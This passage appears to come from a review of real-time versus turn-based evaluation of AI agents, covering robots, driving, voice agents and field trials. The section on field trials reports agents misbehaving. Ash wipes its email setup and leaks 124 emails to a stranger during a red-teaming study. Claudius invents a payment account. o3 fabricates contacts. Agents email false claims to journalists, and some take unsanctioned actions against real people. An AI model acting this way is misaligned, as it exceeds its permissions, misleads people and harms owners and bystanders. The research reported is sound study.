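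Some silences may come from the test equipment. Voice systems use a loudness threshold to decide whether somebody is speaking. Bhosale and colleagues found that, at the default setting, one synthetic caller never triggered the agent in 27 sessions. In 67 of 128 simulations, the agent greeted the caller and then went silent. Lowering the threshold mostly solved the problem. A tester who didn't check the threshold could easily blame the agent's turn-taking when the system had not detected the caller's speech.

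Simulated callers are also more patient than real people, as both Ray and colleagues and Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge. A real caller might hang up after a five-second silence that a simulated one tolerates, so tests with simulated callers could understate how much bad timing matters. However, the 14 failures that the simulated caller caused in τ-Voice make the agents look worse than they are.

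The recordings in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 have natural hesitations and accents, but they can't react to the agent. The speaker doesn't stop when the agent interrupts, or ask whether anyone is there when the agent says nothing. Each recording tests whether the agent handles one request at the right moment, but not how an early mistake affects the rest of a conversation.

None of these benchmarks uses live human callers, and Ray and colleagues leave such studies to future work. Companies' agents do take calls from people. According to Doolpa, xAI says its agent resolves 70% of inquiries on the phone line of Starlink, the satellite internet service, without human help. That figure comes from the company selling the agent, and a resolution rate can't show whether the other calls failed because of timing, mishearing or a request the agent couldn't handle.

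## Which feedback failures appear only when time keeps running?

When an agent's action changes what it observes next, one error can lead to another. A car that drifts slightly to the left sees the road from a new angle and may then steer worse. Such errors can compound in any closed-loop test, even if the simulator pauses while the model computes. Another kind of failure requires delay, because it happens when a sensible correction takes effect too late and creates the next error.

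### When a good correction arrives late

A small example separates the two. Suppose an agent has to keep a vehicle on a line. Let $x(n)$ be the vehicle's distance from the line at tick $n$, and suppose that the agent moves it back by 1.5 times the distance it observed. Engineers call this factor the gain. With the clock paused, each correction uses the current position. With the clock running and a response that comes one tick late, it uses the previous one:

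$$\text{paused: } x(n+1) = x(n) - 1.5\,x(n) \qquad\qquad \text{running: } x(n+1) = x(n) - 1.5\,x(n-1)$$

Both vehicles start at a distance of 1, and the delayed one was also there a tick earlier.

| Tick | Correction on time | Correction one tick late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −0.031 | 3.625 |

The agent overcorrects in both cases, but the vehicle settles on the line with the paused clock. With the running clock, the agent corrects for a position the vehicle has already left, and the swings grow.

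A general gain $k$ shows when this happens. Without delay, each tick multiplies the distance by $1-k$, so the distance shrinks if $k$ is between 0 and 2. With one tick of delay, substituting $x(n) = z^n$ gives

$$z^2 - z + k = 0$$

The two solutions multiply to the gain, $k$. When $k$ is above ¼, they are complex numbers of equal size, $\sqrt{k}$, so the swings shrink only if $k$ is below 1. At a gain of 1.5, the swings grow by about 22% per tick. When $k$ is positive but no more than ¼, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the vehicle also settles.

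An agent with a gain below 1 therefore passes on both clocks, and one with a gain above 2 fails on both. Between 1 and 2, the agent passes the paused test and fails the running one. The safe range keeps shrinking as the delay grows. For a delay of $d$ ticks, the limit is $2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$:

| Delay in ticks | Highest stable gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
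| 10 | 0.15 |

An agent that is ten ticks late has to correct very gently, which makes it slow to recover from anything.

An agent that remembers the correction it has already sent can work out where the vehicle will be when the next one takes effect, and the vehicle then settles as if there were no delay. This is why Ramstedt and Pal's real-time scheme includes the action already under way in the agent's input. The remedy works perfectly only while nothing else pushes the vehicle.

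### Driving errors that build up without delay

Driving research has the longest record of failures that tests on fixed data miss. An open-loop test compares a model's planned path or steering with a human driver's on recorded footage, while a closed-loop test lets the model drive a simulated car. The driving benchmark *NuPlan* (2021) includes two closed-loop versions, one in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and one in which they respond to the car.

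Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models and tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator. The absolute correlation between a model's mean squared steering error on recorded data and its driving success was only 0.39. They had first discarded the half of the models with the most error on recorded data, which tends to weaken a correlation. But the same procedure gave 0.77 when the recorded data included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to each side. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has started to drift, so they test whether the model can recover.

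Two of the models had similar average steering errors on recorded data. In driving trials, one crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. A single large error in a bend can cause a crash but barely changes an average over hours of driving.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that one kind of score can rise while the other falls. All scores run from 0 to 100.

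| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 | 7 ms |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 | 64 ms |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 | 91 ms |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 | 96 ms |

PDM-Open predicts the human driver's path better than any other planner in the table, yet it drives worse than IDM, a set of rules more than twenty years old. In one scenario it begins to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road. Slow computation can't explain this, because PDM-Open is the fastest of the five planners.

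PDM-Hybrid shows that an open-loop score may have little to do with driving. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and changes the rest to look more like human driving. This doubles the open-loop score but doesn't change how the car drives, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that closed-loop tests may favour IDM because the simulated traffic follows similar rules. The concern is fair for the reactive version, but IDM scores almost the same when the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

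The gap persists in current models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) compared four models on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans made from recorded moments, and in three closed-loop simulators built from real driving data. On NAVSIM, 86–95% of the models' plans for turns succeeded. When the same models drove in the simulators, they completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was looser. A replay of the human drive completed at least 88% of turns.

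Gao and colleagues then intervened at the junction. They rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered turns that three models normally completed. This caused the models to fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, always when the rotation was towards one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They also tried to correct 71 failed turns by rotating each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, compared with 3 when the direction of the rotation was random.

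These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they show that a small error in the car's heading can cause a failure and that removing the error can prevent one. They also show that infrequent replanning and late turn commands didn't account for the failures. This counts against a timing explanation, although neither is quite the same as a slow response from the model.

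All these driving failures are evidence against open-loop tests, but they don't show that a test needs a running clock. A simulator that pauses for every decision would still let the car drift into the same failures.

### Late answers without feedback

*Towards Streaming Perception* covers the reverse case, delay without feedback. Its benchmark compares a detector's latest output with the street as it looks now, but the detector doesn't control anything, so an early mistake can't change the later footage.

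One study tested object detectors on city video at 30 frames per second and measured average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 100. An accurate detector that needs 700 milliseconds per frame scored 38.0 when each output was compared with the frame it had processed. It scored only 6.2 when each output was compared with the street at the moment the output arrived, because by then the video had moved on 21 frames.

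| Setup | Time per frame | Score against the current street |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Same, choosing when to start | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| Same, also predicting motion | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Larger input image, with both methods | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fast detector keeps up with the camera but works on heavily shrunken images and misses too many objects. Once the system predicts where objects are going, it can use a slower detector, because prediction makes up for part of the delay.

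A detector can sometimes give a more current answer by waiting for the next frame before it starts processing. Suppose that processing takes 1.6 frame intervals and the detector finishes frame 0 at time 1.6. If it immediately starts on frame 1, which is already 0.6 intervals old, it finishes at 3.2. If it waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.6. When the benchmark checks the answer at time 4, the detector's latest output describes frame 2 if it waited and frame 1 if it did not.

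Simulating an unlimited number of processors raised the best score only to 20.3. Extra processors let the system work on many frames at once, but they don't process any single frame faster. According to *DaDe* (2022), a system built to predict exactly one frame ahead can collapse if processing takes longer than one frame.

### Robots that start to shake

Robot control combines delay with feedback. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tested a two-armed robot on tasks such as striking a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. The robot's model takes in camera images and plans 50 small movements at a time, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each plan takes 76 milliseconds to produce, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, so the robot makes four or five movements before the new plan is ready.

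The simplest solution is to stop the robot while the model computes, as much earlier work did. If nothing else in the room moves, this is the closest a physical robot gets to pausing the clock. Another solution, temporal ensembling, keeps the robot moving and averages the old and new plans where they overlap. But if one plan goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, the averaged path can hit the obstacle.

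Black and colleagues ran the robot at its normal delay and with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds. With stopping, the robot's rate of progress fell steadily as the delay grew. Both versions of averaging ran at the normal delay, but with either amount of extra delay the robot oscillated strongly enough to trigger its protective stop.

Of the experiments in this section, this one is the most similar to the vehicle example. Only the delay changed, while the robot, model and tasks stayed the same. The cause may not be exactly the same, though, because the robot's plans can also jump from one strategy to another. Averaging also performed poorly in simulated tasks even without any delay. But a tester who had run averaging only at the normal delay wouldn't have known that another tenth of a second would make it unusable.

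Their own method, real-time chunking, works like this:

1. While the robot carries out the current plan, the model starts on the next one.
2. The software estimates the delay, using the longest of several recent delays to be safe.
3. It fixes the movements that the robot will have made before the new plan is ready.
4. The model fills in the rest, staying close to the old plan at first and gradually gaining freedom to change it.

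Holding fixed the movements already under way serves the same purpose as remembering the pending correction in the vehicle example. The method takes 97 milliseconds to compute instead of 76, but the robot lost no performance with either amount of extra delay. It also completed tasks sooner than the robot that stopped, even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses. It apparently made fewer mistakes, so the harm from stopping isn't limited to the time spent waiting.

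They also built 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, and varied the delay from zero to four steps, with 2,048 trials per setting. Real-time chunking was the most robust to delay, and its lead over the next-best method widened as the delay grew. They needed new tasks because little moves in most simulated robot tests unless the robot moves it. A robot can score almost perfectly in those tests while carrying out a long series of movements without reacting to anything new.

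Later work treats some delay as unavoidable. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls producing a complete plan within a single control step "practically unattainable". *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) keeps the delay constant by adding idle time whenever the model finishes early, so every plan in its main experiments arrives after eight steps, or about 267 milliseconds. This makes methods easier to compare, but testing at a single delay can't show how much delay a robot can handle before it begins to shake.

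A robot can move without pausing and still fail because its plan no longer fits what is in front of it. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as an unbroken supply of actions and notes that this doesn't guarantee success.

### Two agents repair the same system

When several agents share files or servers, one agent can change them while another is thinking. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs a company's services. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to make a test copy of one service, and the copy would later receive a small share of real traffic.

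| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists three faulty services; the test copy doesn't exist yet |
| 4.5 s | B checks which version the service is running, and it is still the faulty one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the test copy with the faulty version |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. B would also have copied the repaired version if it had been four seconds slower.

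Lyu and colleagues say that neither agent made a reasoning error. That is a little generous to agent A, which listed the new copy in its final check but judged it to be outside the task. A more careful agent might have checked which version it was running.

They also built ten sets of tasks in which agents were likely to conflict. When the agents worked at the same time without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. With CoAgent, which notifies an agent when something it relied on has changed, correctness was within 5% of that of agents working one at a time, and the agents finished 1.4 times as fast. Traditional locks barely improved speed because an agent holds its locks while its model generates a response, making the others wait. Because the tasks were designed to cause conflicts, the 13% pass rate is weak evidence of how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

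*S-Bus* (2026) describes a well-known kind of conflict in which two agents read the same version of an object, and both then save changes to it without reading it again. The error with the test copy doesn't fit that definition, because the two agents never changed the same object. Checking for conflicting edits would have missed the error, and giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented it.

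A tester doesn't necessarily need a running clock to find such errors. A harness could let A list the services, then let B read and copy, and then return to A, pausing everything while each model computes. But the tester can't let each agent finish before the next one starts. As with changing web pages, only a running clock can show how often the bad order occurs. Most benchmarks don't separate these causes. *Position* (2026) points out that an overall success rate can't show whether agents failed because they lacked ability or because they interfered with each other.

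### Choosing at the same moment

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested simultaneous decisions with a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, no forks are left and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock. Each philosopher was a copy of the same model. The table gives the share of games that ended in deadlock, over 20 or 30 games per cell.

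| Model | All choose at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Four of the five language models did much better when they took turns. Claude was the exception because it waited too often, and games that ran out of steps also counted as deadlocks. Random choices did well in the simultaneous game, which is hard because identical agents tend to make identical moves.

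This experiment varies concurrency but not delay, because the game pauses while the models choose. A turn-based test can therefore produce these deadlocks, provided that the agents choose without seeing each other's moves. When copies of Gemini could exchange three rounds of messages before each move, they had no deadlocks in 20 games, though a single round made little difference. In real time, three rounds of discussion would delay each move, and *DPBench* doesn't measure whether the discussion would still be worth the delay.

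### Trading agents and human partners

Two agents can also cause a delay failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose two trading agents see the same gap between a share's price and its value, and each trades enough to close 80% of it. Together they trade enough to close 160% of the gap, which is a gain of 1.6.

| | Correction on time (limit 2) | Correction one tick late (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
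| One agent, gain 0.8 | Settles | Settles |
| Two agents, gain 1.6 | Settles | Swings grow |

Testing each agent alone on a running clock would miss this failure, and so would testing both together on a paused one.

It is not yet known whether real trading agents behave like this. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems whose evaluations it classes as closed-loop. It found descriptions of how orders were carried out for 47 of them, and it lists delay and the effect of an agent's own orders on prices among the unsolved problems. Its definition of closed-loop includes tests on historical prices, where an agent's decisions change its own holdings but usually can't change the recorded prices. HFTBench, described earlier, also replays a recorded day. To test for growing price swings, researchers would have to let several agents move a shared price and then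 vary the agents' delay.

There is also little evidence about people and agents acting together. In Travnik and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, each press of the stop button was a separate trial, and Wen and colleagues' Overcooked scores don't show how a human partner would adapt to a slow agent. A person who gets no response may repeat the request or start doing the job, and the agent's late action then adds to what the person has already done. Measuring this would require experiments that delay the agent by different amounts and record what both partners do next.

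## What do trials with real people and open systems add?

Researchers can isolate the effect of delay in a test by controlling everything else, but they give up most of that control in a field trial. Real people write to the agent, websites change without warning, and the agent may run for weeks. Such trials reveal failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but the cause is often unclear.

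### Five ways to test in the open

| Method | What testers record | Who can intervene | What they can't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on live websites | Pages, actions and results | The tester | The site as it was that day |
| Agent runs a business or shares a chat server with people | Messages, sales and changes to files | Owners, staff and customers | People's reactions |
| Test with internet access | Commands, network traffic and model output | The tester, if somebody is watching | The state of outside systems |
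| Shadow running | Live observations and the agent's proposed actions | Whoever does the real work | Nothing the agent did, because it never acted |
| Staged release | Outcomes, complaints and corrections | The operator and users | A customer's first encounter with the agent |

People who test agents on the web have to choose between realism and repeatability. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Online-Mind2Web benchmark includes content that changes while the agent works, whereas the REAL benchmark uses copies of eleven websites with fixed starting states. If an agent fails on a live shopping site because of a pop-up, the site may remove the pop-up before the tester can try again.

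In shadow running, the agent receives live observations and decides what to do, but the harness only records the decision, and a person or an older system does the work. In the plane-ticket case described earlier, the tester could see from the log that the fare had passed the user's limit before the click would have landed, and so find the stale action without buying anything. Over many decisions, the tester could also measure how often real pages change between the agent's observation and its action in a way that makes the action wrong, which the experiments on changing web pages didn't measure.

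The agent's click never takes effect, though, so the next page the agent sees is the one the person opened. Shadow running is therefore an open-loop test in real time. It can catch late decisions, but it can't show an agent reacting to the results of its own late corrections.

In a staged release, the agent does act, at first for a few users or with few permissions. The operator expands its use if monitoring finds no serious problem. A small first stage can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent mishandles one phone call in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in the first 100 calls is

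$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$$

and it takes about 3,000 calls to raise that chance to 95%. A staged release does allow a controlled experiment on timing. The operator can't pause the callers, but it can add a second of delay to a random half of the calls and compare the results.

### A shop, a village and a chat server

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month, according to VentureBeat. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April 2025, it claimed it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't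 know what triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and expanded to New York and London. It also gave Claudius better tools, new instructions and two AI colleagues, one of them a manager. The business began to make money, but the manager may not have been the reason. Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager also approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights, it and Claudius chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same period, so we can't tell from the sales figures which change helped.

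The AI Village is a longer trial, run by the research group AI Digest. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews its first nine months, from April to December 2025, when 19 models worked on 16 goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and an email account, and the agents shared a group chat. The project grew from four agents running two hours each weekday to 11 agents running four hours.

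One of the worst setbacks began when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents believed the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed for most of two weeks to put a product on sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It blamed faulty software and published a plea for help.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, used email, and talked to people and each other on two Discord chat servers. The team reported eleven case studies and published the full Discord logs.

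In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it reset its whole email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the secret was still in the online mailbox. In another case, Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

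People often stepped in during these trials, so an agent's later success may depend on help it wouldn't get in ordinary use. In Shapira and colleagues' study, many agents got stuck during setup, and the researchers repaired them by hand or with separate coding agents. In the AI Village, viewers could at first write to the agents and help them out of trouble.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Failure | Most likely cause | Could a turn-based test catch it? |
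|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs didn't run on time | Timing, because of software bugs | Only with a simulated clock |
| Two agents answered each other for nine days | Length of run | Yes, with enough turns |
| A stranger obtained 124 email records | Real people | Yes, if somebody plays the stranger |
| Customers won unwise discounts | Real people | Yes, if somebody plays the customers |
| Ten large emails overwhelmed a mail server | Access to real systems | Yes, on a copy with the same limits |
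| Gemini couldn't put a product on sale | Poor aim, possibly timing | Only if poor aim was the cause |
| Claudius claimed to be a person | Unknown | Unknown |

Among Shapira and colleagues' cases, the scheduled jobs come closest to a timing failure. Each agent was supposed to check for work every 30 minutes and run other jobs at set times, but the software often failed to start either. This is a fault in the harness, so it isn't evidence of whether the agents think too slowly.

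A turn-based test could reproduce the nine-day conversation in under an hour, provided that the tester let it continue. A researcher had told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they used only about 60,000 tokens. At the speed that Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's models, generating that many tokens would take about 47 minutes.

Shapira and colleagues designed that test after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and their owner shut one of them down. It then turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages, and so had partly caused what looked like a failure of long runs.

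A failure under pressure to act quickly isn't necessarily a timing failure either. The stranger who obtained the emails told Ash that time was running out, and that claim could have the same effect in a turn-based chat, where the clock stops while the agent thinks.

Access to real systems often determines how much harm an error does, rather than whether the agent makes it. An agent in a closed test can invent a list of contacts, but it can't use the list to bother anyone. The four causes also don't fully explain the contact list error, which began as one model's false belief and spread because the other models agreed with it.

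Gemini's misplaced clicks are harder to explain, since a click could miss because the model aimed badly or because the page moved while the model was deciding. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith says that AI Digest now tells Gemini agents to look up an element's position before clicking it, which suggests that aim was the main problem. To rule out timing, a researcher would need a screenshot from the moment each click landed, or a second run in which the page stayed still.

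The comparisons reported from the AI Village varied the chat, the number of agents and the harness, but never the clock. Tekofsky calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". When the organisers repeated a gaming contest without the shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found instead of copying each other. In a few other repeats, one agent working alone did about as well as the whole group. The organisers also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference.

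Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business described earlier, is a turn-based counterpart to Project Vend. But it also replaces the real customers, so if Claude earned more there than in Anthropic's office, the difference could come from the lack of time pressure or from customers who never asked for free products.

Sometimes the cause of a failure becomes clear only when the failure recurs. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, replies from an agent called Quinn broke off with an "unknown error", which could easily look like a lost connection or a timeout. The error kept appearing when the agent discussed politically sensitive topics, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers concluded from this pattern that the model's Chinese provider was cutting the answers off.

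Retrying a failed decision with the clock paused works less well for a conversation than for a saved game. A researcher could replay the transcript up to the failure, but if the agent answers differently, nobody knows how the other person would have replied.

### Tools that change between runs

Live services also change while no agent is using them. A company may rename a tool, require an additional detail or shut the service down. Such a change can make an agent fail even if it has unlimited time to decide.

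In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They checked remote servers on one hosting platform every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also examined the version histories of 515 servers and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

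A rough calculation separates this slow change from a change during a single decision. If working servers stop at random at a constant rate $\mu$, the weekly checks imply

$$\mu = \frac{\ln(72.7/52.0)}{11} \approx 0.030 \text{ per week}$$

Over the 11 weeks between the first and last checks, 28% of the working servers would stop working. At that rate, the chance that a given server stops during a ten-second decision is about one in two million. Weekly checks miss most short outages, so an agent would probably lose a connection more often than that rate implies, but long-term decay would rarely be the reason.

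To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers over five rounds, much as a developer might. They then ran 12 models on 201 tasks with the original tools, with the tools as they stood after three rounds, and with the tools after all five. Another language model scored how well each agent fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10. The tools never changed during a run, so response latency did not affect the result.

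| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

The three models performed almost equally at first, but Opus was clearly ahead after the changes. An outdated test can therefore hide differences between agents, just as a turn-based one can.

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it looked up all the trains between the two cities and earned a perfect score. The altered description told it where to find station codes. The agent then searched only between two particular stations, and its score fell to 5.

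Liu and colleagues say that such changes disrupt established workflows. But each run began with the current tool descriptions, so the agents had no established workflow to disrupt. A simpler explanation is that the altered tools were harder to use or suited the tasks less well, since the researchers had written and selected the tasks for the original tools. Adding tools lowered scores by almost a full point, while removing them had little effect.

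On 86 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower with 50 real older versions of the servers than with the current versions. This supports the idea that agents do worse when the tools don't match the tasks, but it doesn't show that real updates harm them, because the older tools produced the lower score.

A turn-based test can catch these failures if testers rerun it with up-to-date tools. In a trial that lasts for months, it is harder to tell whether slow change or something else caused a failure. If an agent could list a product in May but not in July, the website might have changed, the agent's accumulated notes might have misled it, or the page might have moved just before the agent clicked.

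### Harm to people outside the trial

Trials on open systems can reach bystanders who haven't agreed to take part. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. According to Tekofsky, only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

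When the organisers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, GPT-5.2 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches research skills. Willison published a screenshot of the email, whose subject line was "Thank you for The Carpentries open training (no reply needed)". Some people who received such emails regarded them as spam.

The organisers now require agents to request approval before contacting strangers, and the organisers approve a message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Anthropic used similar protections with Claudius, which couldn't send real emails in the first phase and had to ask a person before buying anything in the second.

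These protections also change the timing of the test. If somebody takes an hour to approve a purchase, the price the agent relied on is an hour old, however quickly the model answered. The trial then measures the agent and its supervisor together, so it can't show how the agent would time its actions alone.

Tests with internet access carry a more serious risk. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with internet access, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most evaluation work after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

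The risk to bystanders also limits what researchers can learn about causes. To find out whether delay caused a harmful email, they would need to recreate the situation many times, with and without the delay. They can't keep sending false claims to journalists, so they would have to use simulated recipients and would lose the real reactions that only the field trial could provide.

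## When is a turn-based test enough, and how can it be made to catch timing failures?

A turn-based test is enough when nothing that matters to an action is likely to change before the action takes effect. To check this, a tester has to compare the action age with the average time between changes that would make the action wrong. If the action relies on something the agent read several steps earlier, the tester uses the longer check-to-use gap instead of the action age.

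Write $A$ for the average gap, $T$ for the average time between relevant changes, and $N$ for the number of actions in a task. If the changes come at random, as in the toy model of thinking time, then

$$\text{expected stale actions per task} \le \frac{N A}{T}$$

If this number is far below the failure rate the tester can accept, a turn-based test will miss very little.

When a task has a fixed deadline, the average response time isn't enough, because only answers slower than the deadline fail. The tester also needs to know how long the slowest answers take.

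### A repository and an order page

Suppose a coding agent works alone in a repository. It takes 60 seconds per action, but nobody else edits the files, so no action can go stale. A turn-based test would be enough even if the agent were ten times slower. The exception is a process that the agent starts itself, such as a long build that hasn't finished when the agent reads the results.

Suppose an agent may buy a product only below a certain price, and the order page refreshes the price every four seconds. The agent clicks ten seconds after reading the price, which is within the 5 to 15 seconds that Jiang and colleagues give for one step of reasoning. The price refreshes two or three times before the click. If one refresh in 100 raises the price above the limit, a relevant change happens every 400 seconds on average.

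| Task | Gap | Time between relevant changes | Expected changes per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, agent alone | 60 s | No changes | 0 |
| Repository, one relevant edit per working day | 60 s | 8 hours | 0.002 |
| Order page, spending limit | 10 s | 400 s | 0.025 |
| Order page, limit checked just before the click | 0.13 s | 400 s | 0.0003 |
| Order page, user wants the exact price shown | 10 s | 4 s | 2.5 |

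If the user sets a spending limit, about 25 orders in 1,000 would exceed it, and a paused test would catch none of them. Rechecking the price just before the click, with the same gap between check and action that Jiang and colleagues measured for their own check, would reduce the failures to about one order in 3,000. If the user instead wants the exact price shown, and every refresh changes it, almost every order would go wrong. The tester therefore has to decide which changes matter before measuring how often they occur.

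### What a paused clock does better

With a fixed seed, an environment that pauses while the agent thinks gives the same result whenever the agent takes the same actions, however busy the server is. A tester can therefore run hundreds of tasks at once without affecting the scores. In a real-time environment, the extra load would slow the agent down and lower its scores.

Pausing the clock also helps measure reasoning separately from speed, and it can show differences between strong agents that all fail when the clock is running. On the Time tasks in Gaia2, the simulated-phone benchmark by Froger and colleagues, Qwen3-235B Thinking, Grok-4 and GPT-5 at high effort all scored 0.0%. On its Search tasks, which have no comparable deadlines, they scored 36%, 58% and 80%, respectively.

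Offline tests can also rank agents well. *AgentVQA* (2026), an offline benchmark of visual understanding, ranked 12 models much as a closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.895. That figure comes from the category most similar to the closed-loop tasks, so agreement may be weaker in other categories. The ranking might also change when the clock is running, as it did for two models in Pan and colleagues' games.

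When a team does need to test agents with a running clock, it may be able to use fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that a subset of tasks can preserve the ranking of agents even when it predicts their scores badly. On one web benchmark, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 although the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent. Such a subset helps a team choose between agents, but not decide whether the best one fails too often to deploy.

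### Four ways to adapt a turn-based test

A tester can keep much of this control and still catch some timing failures.

| Adaptation | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Apply each action to a later state | Stale actions and growing overcorrections | An agent that thinks too long, if every answer gets the same delay |
| Change the environment between observation and action | Clicks on the wrong target, purchases at an outdated price | Changes the designer didn't foresee, and answers that miss a deadline |
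| Replay measured latencies | Missed deadlines and harm from the slowest answers | Delays under conditions that nobody recorded |
| Report paused and running scores together | The size of the loss and changes in ranking | The cause of an individual failure |

**Applying the action to a later state.** The harness stops the environment while the model computes, moves it forward by a set number of steps under the default action, and then carries out the model's choice. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the usual conversion for robots:

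$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

$\delta$ is the computing time, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the fatal left turn in Snake, 824 milliseconds divided by 667 rounds down to $d = 1$, so one tick passes without the new command, which takes effect on the next tick. If the harness applied the command on the first tick, the snake would survive and the test would miss the failure.

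Experiments with robot models show that a test can catch timing failures without a running clock. *RAVEL* (2026) paused the simulator during every computation but varied the age of the image the model received. An old image poses the same problem for the agent as a late action. Raising the image's age from two steps to eight cut the success rate from 46.89% to 31.11% on the same 450 episodes.

The same kind of test can show whether a remedy works. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a robot succeeded on 85.2% of long tasks when it reused an outdated interpretation of the scene, compared with 92.0% when the interpretation was current. Training the robot for the delay and giving it information about its recent movements raised success to 91.2%.

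A fixed delay has no effect on a stored copy of a website where nothing changes during the wait. The delay is also the same length for long and short answers, so an agent gains nothing by hurrying when a decision is urgent.

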